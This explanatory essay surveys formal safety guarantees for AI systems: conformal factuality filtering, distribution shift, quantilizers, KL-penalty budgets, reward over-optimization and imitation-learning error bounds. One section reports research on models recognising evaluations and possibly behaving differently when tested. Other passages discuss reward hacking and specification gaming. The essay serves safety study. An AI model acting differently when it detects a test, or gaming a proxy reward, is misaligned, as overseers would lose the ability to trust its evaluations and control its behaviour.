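Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. When they asked for short biographies, only about 25% of the original answers were free of false or unverifiable claims. Raising that share to 80% required removing about half of the claims. Raising it by 15 points required removing about a quarter of the claims on questions from a search engine, and about a tenth on mathematics problems. One biography of a Romanian activist and historian was reduced to two sentences giving his name, dates, nationality, region of origin and the fact that he was an activist. The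 share of correct answers varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each split had only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing.

More recent work shows the drawbacks of higher targets. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, look up evidence in up to three rounds before answering questions from three datasets of 60 questions each. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims before filtering. The table gives the range after filtering.

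| Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65–93% | 45–83% | 70–81% |
| 85% | 46–85% | 30–69% | 74–86% |
| 90% | 32–78% | 20–60% | 74–90% |
| 92.5% | 21–70% | 12–50% | 73–92% |
| 95% | 10–51% | 4–31% | 72–95% |

GPT-4o-mini did worst on the search-engine questions. At the 95% target, 96.4% of its outputs counted as correct, but about 90% were empty. Of the outputs that still contained text, 72% had support for every claim. A user who reads only non-empty answers would therefore find unsupported claims in 28% of them, even though the system's 95% guarantee is valid.

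Some of the loss comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 cases, the rank for 95% coverage is also 30, so the worst calibration answer sets the threshold and the expected coverage is 30/31, or 96.8%. With more cases, coverage could be closer to 95% and the system could keep somewhat more text. The labels are another weakness, because the same model wrote the answers and judged whether the evidence supported them. A mistake it made in both roles would count as a correct claim.

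In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) had models write about eight topics, with 300 answers on each. Even at an 80% target, a single threshold for all topics deleted between 79% and 88% of Gemma-3 12B's claims, depending on the topic. It deleted about 81% of the correct claims and left fewer than five claims in an average answer.

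The same threshold also protected some topics better than others. After filtering, 88% of the answers about films were fully correct, but only 65% of those about artworks were. Setting a separate threshold for each of the eight topics brought them all to between 79% and 81%. A method that predicts from the prompt how strict the threshold should be did almost as well, at 78% to 81%, without being given the topic. But its theorem still covers only the average over all prompts, so the improvement for each topic is an experimental result and not a guarantee.

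Heavy filtering is needed partly because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as incorrect. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims is fully correct only 36% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each claim would have to be right 98.9% of the time. A more capable model that writes longer and more detailed answers may therefore need more filtering, even if its individual claims are more reliable.

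Better confidence scores would let the system delete false claims without losing as many true ones, but larger models don't reliably provide better scores. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared scorers from several model families. They found that using Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters as the scorer left as many useful answers after filtering as using the 32-billion-parameter version. Small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim did as well as large general models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

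Another option is to lower the guaranteed probability when the question is hard. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let this probability vary from case to case, so a user might get a fuller answer with a weaker guarantee. This seems better than an empty answer, as long as the user sees the lower probability.

### Limiting the average loss

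Conformal risk control replaces the all-or-nothing standard with any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of an image's tumour pixels that a program misses. The developer picks the most permissive threshold whose average loss on the n calibration cases is at most

α − (1 − α)/n

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The small deduction allows for the possibility that the new case has the maximum loss of 1. It also means the limit on sample size applies here too. With 500 cases and an α of 0.1%, the permitted average loss is below zero, so even zero loss on all 500 cases is not low enough.

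*IntroConformal* (2026) sets this kind of limit on the share of false claims in a model's descriptions of images, and defines the loss of an empty description as zero. The standard proof assumes that a stricter threshold, which deletes more claims, never increases the loss. But if an answer has three true claims and one false one, deleting a true claim raises the false share from a quarter to a third. A developer can repair the proof by assigning each threshold the highest loss found there or at any stricter threshold, though this deletes more claims.

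A limit on the average loss also doesn't control how errors are distributed. In medical advice, a 5% limit could mean one false claim in every 20-claim answer or one entirely false answer in every 20, which are very different risks.

### Guarantees for reasoning and agents

Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument, since a true step may not make sense without the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. This helps with a finished chain of reasoning, but it doesn't cover the actions an agent then takes based on its conclusions.

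The nearest result for agents is MiCP, a 2026 method by Rehman and Yeh for systems that reason over several turns. It divides a permitted error rate among the turns and decides when to stop, with a coverage guarantee for the result. Longer tasks require more calibration data because each turn gets a smaller share of the error rate. If a developer splits a total error rate of 5% equally over 50 turns, each turn may fail 0.1% of the time, which requires at least 999 calibration cases for every turn.

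A developer can avoid this division by treating a whole task as one case, which means recording complete runs, giving each a single score and calibrating on those scores. But a filter can change the run it is filtering. Suppose a developer records 1,000 runs of a coding agent, uses them to set a threshold for blocking risky commands, and then switches the filter on. An agent whose command is blocked will try another, and may end up in a situation that none of the recorded runs contained. The runs with the filter are then no longer exchangeable with the runs used to set its threshold. To restore the guarantee, the developer would have to collect new runs with the filter on, and do so again after each change to the filter.

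### When the new case comes from somewhere else

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculated how much coverage a failure of exchangeability can cost. Let Z be the full sequence of n calibration cases and the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case has swapped places with calibration case i. Then

loss of coverage ≤ [TV(Z, Z¹) + … + TV(Z, Zⁿ)] / (n + 1)

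where TV is the total variation distance. Under exchangeability, every term is zero.

A simpler bound applies when the calibration cases all come from one distribution and the new case comes independently from another. Because only the new case's distribution differs, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If this distance is 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes an 85% guarantee, which may still be useful. The same distance multiplies the permitted error rate by more when the original guarantee is stronger. A 99.9% guarantee becomes 94.9%, so the permitted error rate rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, which is 51 times as high.

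Chen and colleagues observed such failures in text. They set a threshold using 50 examples written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. In another test, they replaced between a tenth and a half of the true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality fell sharply. When they also added enough false claims to the calibration data, factuality returned to the target, but many more answers were empty.

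Giving recent cases more weight can help when data change gradually. On records of electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method of Barber and colleagues stayed close to it. But discounting old cases has a similar effect to having fewer of them. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, all past cases together count as at most 99, however long the record. Any target above 99% then produces a set that contains every possible answer.

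Larger shifts require a different weighting, in which each calibration case counts in proportion to the density ratio, meaning how common such cases are now divided by how common they were in calibration. If 10% of the calibration questions were in French but 50% of users now write in French, each French case should count five times and each of the others about 0.56 times. This restores coverage if the ratio is known exactly or very nearly, and if the relation between questions and correct answers has stayed the same. For a kind of task that never appeared in calibration, the density ratio is infinite and there are no calibration cases to reweight.

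A shift in the tasks doesn't always reduce coverage, because coverage depends only on the scores. If a capable model makes errors of the same size and frequency on a new kind of task, its old threshold still works. This is an advantage of capability, but confirming that the threshold still works requires labelled cases of the new kind.

Calibration examples for new tasks are often missing. People give a more capable model work that its predecessors couldn't do, so the calibration set tends to contain older tasks. The labels are also harder to get. Checking a date in a biography takes a minute, while checking a long proof or a new drug design may take an expert weeks, and 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 such checks.

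### Models that recognise a test

Some models can also tell calibration cases from real ones. Researchers often study this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They measure the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random test prompt higher than a random prompt from ordinary use. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes had AUROCs above 0.7 for all six models studied. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model said it was being tested so frequently that the results would have been unreliable.

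The evidence on model size is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness rises with size as a power law in four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, sampled more sizes within each family, using 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families, and found no such general law. In some families, awareness rose and fell with size, or declined. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where a probe worked best moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones, so probing the same layer in every model could make this shift look like a change in the strength of awareness.

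The cues that models use to recognize a test may also change with size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that, among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, larger ones rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. Making a test look less like an exam may therefore work for a small model but fail for a larger one, which can still detect an implausible situation.

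There is less evidence that recognition changes what models do. A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but the model may not use that information. Manek found that the probe signals were consistently stronger than any sign of recognition in the models' behaviour, and that the link between the two differed between model families. In the study of smaller models, editing the prompts and adjusting the activations flipped behaviour in 70.6% of cases on average, over 200 prompts that the models had strongly recognised as tests. This suggests that recognition affects behaviour, but both interventions can alter more than recognition, so the result doesn't show how the models would have behaved in real use.

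A difference between test prompts and those in ordinary use weakens a conformal guarantee, whether or not the model responds to that difference. When two distributions are a total variation distance d apart, no classifier separating them can have an AUROC above 1/2 + d − d²/2. An AUROC of 0.7 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.225. If a developer calibrated a 95% guarantee on the test prompts, the simple bound would guarantee at most 72.5% coverage in ordinary use. The true coverage could still be 95% if the model behaved the same way in both settings, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

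Developers can remove this difference by calibrating on a random sample of real use, with people labelling the answers afterwards. The model then can't distinguish calibration cases from other requests, because they are ordinary requests. For an agent, this means letting it take real actions before the guarantee exists, which is hard to justify if some of those actions could be disastrous. A sample of past use can also miss later changes in the model's behaviour. A capable model can often infer the date from a document or a news story, and if it behaves differently after some event, calibration cases from before that event won't show the change.

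## How much risk does optimizing beyond a trusted policy add?

Optimization weakens a conformal guarantee because, by design, it moves a system's behaviour away from that of the people it learned from.

Suppose a careful stock trader causes serious harm in one task out of a million. An AI system that copied the trader exactly would be just as safe but earn no more. To earn more, it needs a score for comparing actions, and the score is usually a proxy that leaves out some of what people care about. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

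The trader's way of working is the trusted policy, and here it is also the base policy from which optimization starts. In practice, the base policy is often only a learned approximation of the trusted one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

### Sampling from the top of the trusted policy

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. At q = 0.01, it makes one of the best-scoring 1% of the trades the trader might have made, while at q = 1 it copies the trader.

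The proof of its guarantee is short. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so making them add up to 1 means dividing each by q. All other actions get zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) Every action therefore satisfies Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by any cost c(a) that is never negative, and adding up over all actions, gives

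Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the cost is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for the rest, the expected cost is the probability of harm, so the same limit applies. The limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The table shows the limit for the trader's one-in-a-million harm, and the average gain in score if scores follow a bell curve.

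| q | Gain in average score (standard deviations) | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 | 1 (vacuous) |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the permitted risk by ten but adds less and less to the score. The true risk may be far below the limit. If harm is unrelated to the score, the risk stays at one in a million for every q. The risk reaches the limit when all the harmful actions rank in the top fraction q by score, which is plausible if the trades that cause crashes are also very profitable.

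*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a way to choose q. If the score overrates the base policy's actions by c on average, it overrates the quantilizer's by at most c/q. A designer who can tolerate an average error of r can set q to c/r. But it is hard to know c or to justify r, and *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

### In what sense is quantilization optimal?

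Suppose a designer knows the base policy's expected cost but not which actions cause it. Another strategy makes some actions more likely than they were under the base policy, and t is the largest factor by which it raises any action's probability. All of the cost might come from the action whose probability rises most, so the designer can't guarantee an expected cost below t times the base policy's. If the strategy sometimes takes an action that the base policy never takes, the designer can't guarantee any limit on the expected cost. For a given t, the strategy with the highest average score gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as t allows and the rest none, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

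Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed how much a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the cost never being negative. Suppose 90% of a nurse's actions have a benefit of 1 that the score omits, and the other 10% have an omitted cost of 9, so the average omitted cost is zero. If the costly actions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only those actions and loses 9 every time. When the omitted benefits can be arbitrarily large, so can this loss, and only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. A limit on the probability of a particular harm doesn't have this problem, since probabilities are never negative.

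The base policy must also deserve trust. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that choose at random among all situations with a high observed reward, without any human example. In one illustration, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. An agent that chooses at random in this way loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward on average if at most 0.1% of situations have false rewards and truly rewarding ones are common enough. The bound guarantees nothing when there may be as many situations with false rewards as with high ones. Choosing at random among high-scoring plans instead of situations can also fail, because thousands of different plans may lead to the shower.

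Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations. One was to drive a car out of a valley, with a proxy that rewarded being further to the right. Another was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, with a proxy that rewarded leaning. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, and the true objective was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained only to maximize the proxy did badly on the true objective in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better.

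The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. A lack of data may partly explain this, since the quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring demonstrations, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied, because there the penalty could only lower the true score.

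### Many ordinary steps can make an extraordinary plan

The factor 1/q applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes separately at each step of a task, the factors multiply, and at q = 0.1 the limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million harm reaches 1 after six steps. A commenter on the online essay *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* points out that a policy may be unlikely even if each of its actions is likely. A trader might borrow to buy more of a rising stock about half the time, but do so twenty times in a row only about one time in a million.

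Ranking whole plans fixes this, because the factor of 1/q then covers the entire task. But it leaves much less room for improvement at each step. A factor of 100 spread evenly over 100 steps makes the preferred action at each step only 4.7% more likely than under the trusted policy. The original problem also returns when a system does many tasks that affect one another, and MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

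Critics have also argued that a quantilizer is little more than a perfect optimizer with a short output. Picking from the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and about 20 at one in a million. In a numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base policy, one of the first 300 will almost certainly be in the top 1%, so an optimizer that can output only nine bits could name a plan at least as good as the quantilizer's typical choice. Conversely, if the base policy favours plans with short descriptions, any plan that fits in a few bits has a fair base probability, and a quantilizer with a suitable q will do about as well as the optimizer. On this argument, anyone who doubts that short outputs make a powerful optimizer safe should also doubt that quantilizers are safe.

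This equivalence holds for the score but not for the harm. An optimizer choosing from a fixed list picks the same plan every time, so if that plan is harmful, the harm is certain. A quantilizer chooses at random, so it is unlikely to pick any one plan unless that plan was already fairly likely under the base policy.

### Best-of-n sampling

An optimizer that gets a fresh random list each time is doing best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers. The base model writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return a harmful answer only if the base model wrote one. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is harmful is at most np. The same bound holds for any other kind of answer, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of returning it by at most n, whatever the score rewards.

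With n = 100, the chance of a one-in-a-million harm can again rise to at most 1 in 10,000, as with a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score rises by 2.5 standard deviations, slightly less than the quantilizer's 2.7, as Taylor's optimality result implies.

Researchers often describe best-of-n by its KL divergence from the base model, using the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

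For n = 100 this gives 3.6 nats. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper limit on the divergence. It is close to the true value when every possible answer is very unlikely, as with long texts. But if a model can only answer "yes" or "no", each with probability 50%, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

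### What a KL budget allows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training raises the predicted reward. To keep the model close to the base policy, developers can subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from that policy. Most implementations as of 2026 use this penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

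Suppose the penalty keeps the divergence below a budget of B nats. Write p for the probability of harm under the base policy and h for its probability after training. Sorting all answers into "harmful" and "harmless" can't increase the KL divergence, a rule called the data processing inequality, so

h log(h/p) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − p)) ≤ B

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same step for success instead of harm, to calculate how far a model has to move before it reliably solves a problem it rarely solved. Expanding the logarithms leaves h log(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is at most log 2. Therefore

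h ≤ (B + log 2) / log(1/p)

For a one-in-a-million harm, log(1/p) is 13.8. A budget of 10 nats allows the harm in about three quarters of tasks. A budget of 20 doesn't limit the harm rate at all, because even a policy that always causes the harm can have a divergence of only 13.8 nats. Solving the first inequality exactly shows that small budgets also give weak guarantees. One nat allows a harm rate of 9.5%, and a tenth of a nat allows 1.2%, which is about 12,000 times the base rate.

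A policy can reach these figures by raising the probabilities of all harmful answers by one factor and lowering those of all harmless answers by another, which uses up the divergence budget exactly. Long answers increase the possible risk because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token answer has a total divergence of 20 nats.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty does not distinguish between a new way to cause harm and a new way to prove a theorem. Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats from the trusted policy, and the way it selects outputs guarantees a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000. A trained policy with the same divergence and no other guarantee could cause the harm in 31% of tasks.

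A KL penalty can give a stronger guarantee if the reward has a fixed range. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by an amount proportional to e^(reward/β), as Beirami and colleagues note. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, no answer becomes more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as it was under the base policy. This bound applies to the exact optimal policy, which training only approximates.

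### When the proxy score keeps rising and quality falls

The KL penalty became popular mainly because it helped in practice. The standard evidence comes from experiments published in 2023 by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. As optimization moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score was still rising, a pattern called over-optimization.

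Later work suggests that errors in the proxy reward cause over-optimization, and that distance from the base policy is a poor guide to where those errors occur. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on. That method avoided over-optimization even at large divergences from the base policy, while the KL-penalized policies began to fail at smaller ones. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but the policy did better without the penalty when the reward model was designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

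Developers can also weaken the guarantee while improving the results by using reference resets, which make the partly trained model the new base for the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that k rounds of this should have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty k times weaker. The proxy rewards roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The guarantee, however, depends on the weaker penalty. In the example with β at 0.2, three rounds raise the largest possible factor from 148 to about 3.3 million, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million harm.

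Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale efforts from 2025 that trained reasoning models without it. One team argued that a large divergence is fine if it supports better reasoning. The paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it. Dropping the penalty is a reasonable choice for quality, but a model trained without it has no proved limit on its distance from the base policy.

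### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty reliably produces real improvement. They modeled the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The result depends on whether the proxy is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For a heavy-tailed proxy, they proved that there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

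The policy in the proof behaves like the base policy almost all the time, but gets a reward above t with probability c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the base policy's probability of getting such a reward. If c = 10 and P = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If P is e^(−t) instead, so that the reward distribution is not heavy-tailed, the divergence stays near 10 nats in both cases.

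If the heavy tail comes from errors, and true value has no such tail, a policy like this earns enormous reward but is no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues found a similar result for selecting only answers above a reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. When the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then have a higher limit on harm and almost no gain in true value.

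If we apply the theorem to harm instead of reward, it also implies that a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy can have an arbitrarily large expected loss when losses are heavy-tailed, as in financial markets. But a quantilizer's expected loss is at most 1/q times the base policy's, however heavy the tail.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value can instead grow without limit as the penalty weakens. Light tails alone are not enough, because the errors may still depend on true value. Suppose the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to mediocre answers.

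Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. A computer search for high-scoring strings also found no sign of heavy tails. Using the best string 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. They therefore suspect that the over-optimization in the 2023 experiments came from errors that depend on true value. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

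A bounded reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but the bound can distort the goal. If a trading system's reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the system has no incentive to avoid larger losses.

### The case for chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence gives more weight than KL to large density ratios, because it averages the ratio itself over the system's own outcomes, then subtracts 1, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm. For a harm whose probability goes from p to h, *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) gives the chi-squared divergence as (h − p)²/(p(1 − p)). If this divergence is at most C, then h is at most about p + √(Cp).

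A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a largest density ratio of 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The table shows how much harm a policy could cause if we knew only that it stayed within one of these values.

| Budget | Limit for a one-in-a-million harm | Limit for a one-in-a-trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of 100 | 0.01% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chi-squared of 99 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
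| KL of 4.6 nats | 38% | 18% |

The gap between the KL and chi-squared limits widens as the harm gets rarer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the limit for an action with probability p under the trusted policy shrinks like √p under a chi-squared budget but only like 1/log(1/p) under a KL budget. A chi-squared penalty is therefore clearly better against rare disasters, but it restricts rare good ideas just as severely. A brilliant method that the trusted policy would use once in a trillion tasks could appear in at most 1 in 100,000.

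A chi-squared budget is also hard to check. If training raises the probability of a harm from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000, that harm alone adds about 100 to the divergence, but a developer who samples 10,000 answers will probably never see it and so will greatly underestimate the divergence. Best-of-n needs no such estimate because its construction enforces the cap, although it has to generate n answers for every one it returns.

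## What happens when the trusted policy has to be learned by imitation?

Quantilizers and KL budgets limit a system's risk only relative to a base policy. The careful stock trader would be a good base policy, but a program can't consult the trader on every decision. Developers record what the trader does, train a model to predict it, and use that model as the base policy. The simplest way to train it is behavior cloning, which treats each recorded situation and the action taken in it as a training example. Language models learn from human text in the same way, with the next token as the action.

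### How small errors build up

Suppose the model picks a different action from the trader in a fraction ε of the situations the trader meets. Over a task of T steps, the chance that it ever departs from the trader's course is at most Tε. Once it does, it may reach situations that never came up in the recordings, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. That is at most T mistakes, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most

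T × Tε = T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. With ε at 0.0001, it allows an average of one extra mistake in a task of 100 steps. In a task of 10,000 steps, it allows 10,000 extra mistakes, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing.

For a rare disaster, the chance of any departure matters more than the number of mistakes, because a single wrong action may be enough to cause it. If the trader causes serious harm in one task out of a million, the upper limit for the model is the trader's rate plus Tε. In a task of 100 steps, that limit is just over 1%, or about 10,000 times the trader's rate. To cut the added risk to one in a million, ε would have to be one in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming such an ε would take about 300 million test decisions with no disagreements.

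Interactive training can remove one factor of T from the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The model acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the model reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. The error rate ε now refers to situations the model itself reaches, and the expected extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

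| Steps (ε = 0.0001) | Chance of any departure | Extra mistakes, T²ε | Extra mistakes, uTε with u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 (vacuous) | 5 |

The last column applies when an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, as a good driver can after drifting slightly out of lane. If a mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can ask the expert what to do as it learns. Interactive training therefore helps least with irreversible mistakes, which are the main reason to want a safety guarantee.

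### When length stops mattering

More recent theory is kinder to behavior cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a 2024 theorem in which the length of the task doesn't appear at all. Suppose the expert's true policy is one of M candidates, and the model is the candidate that gives n complete recordings the highest probability. With probability 1 − δ,

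(squared Hellinger distance between model and expert) ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities. If a harm has probability p under the expert and h under the model, (√h − √p)² can't exceed the squared Hellinger distance between the two. This bound doesn't depend on the task length T, because a recording of a longer task contains more examples, so ε falls as T grows.

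The limit is still weak for rare harms. Suppose ln M is 1,000, which is tiny for a modern network, and the developer has a million complete recordings. With δ at 5%, the limit would allow the trader's one-in-a-million harm to rise to about 0.2%, 2,000 times the original rate.

The theorem also needs the expert's policy to be among the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues examined what happens when it isn't, which must be the usual case for a model of human writing. Even if some candidate is close to the expert, next-token prediction can choose one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to T. A different method avoids this growth but is too slow to use. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that the growth affects any training objective that sums a separate loss for each step, and that for one simple class of models no efficient algorithm can do much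 better, under a standard assumption from cryptography. Greater capability can reduce the error or increase it, since a larger model can come closer to the expert, but people also give it longer tasks.

Recordings of people contain slips, too. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that at each step there is a probability η that the expert's action comes from some source of noise, while the learner has to match the expert without the noise. The number of recordings needed then grows in proportion to

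(1 − η)^(−(T+2))

With η at 1%, this multiplies the number by about 2.8 for tasks of 100 steps and by about 24,000 for tasks of 1,000 steps, because a long recording almost always contains a slip. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert about situations it has reached itself, the number of rounds grows only as a power of T. In experiments on modular arithmetic and school mathematics, interactive training did much better than training on recordings when the teacher was noisy.

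Robots face a further difficulty because their actions, such as the angle of a joint, vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, however long the demonstrations are.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

An imitator can be accurate enough to use on its own and still be a poor base policy for reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues begin with the fact that two policies can both be close to a third in KL divergence and yet infinitely far from each other.

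Suppose the trader would never commit a certain fraud, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. The trader's KL divergence from the imitator is then about 0.000001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. But a budget of 20 nats measured from the imitator permits a policy that always commits the fraud, as it would for any harm to which the imitator gives that probability. The fraudulent policy's divergence from the trader is infinite, so no finite budget measured from the trader would permit it.

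Training does little to stop an imitator from giving small probabilities to actions that the person it imitates would never take, because these probabilities barely raise the average loss. In a new situation, a careful imitator should even give such actions some probability, because its data can't rule them out. Reinforcement learning then searches for whichever of these actions earns the most reward.

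Cohen and colleagues proved how far this can go for an idealized imitator, which treats every possible computer program as a theory of how the person acts. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler programs start with more weight. The weights then rise or fall according to how well each program predicts the person's actions, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of theirs. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly, but it is a standard model of careful and open-minded prediction.

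Any program that predicts the person well can be modified to behave identically until some event E first happens, and from then on to choose actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The modified version needs extra code to describe E and the reward and to search for good actions. If this code takes Δ bits, the modified version's starting weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The two versions make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can change the ratio between their weights.

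When E does happen, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight belongs to programs that now maximize reward. The reward-maximizing policy therefore makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, and

KL(reward maximizer ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ bits

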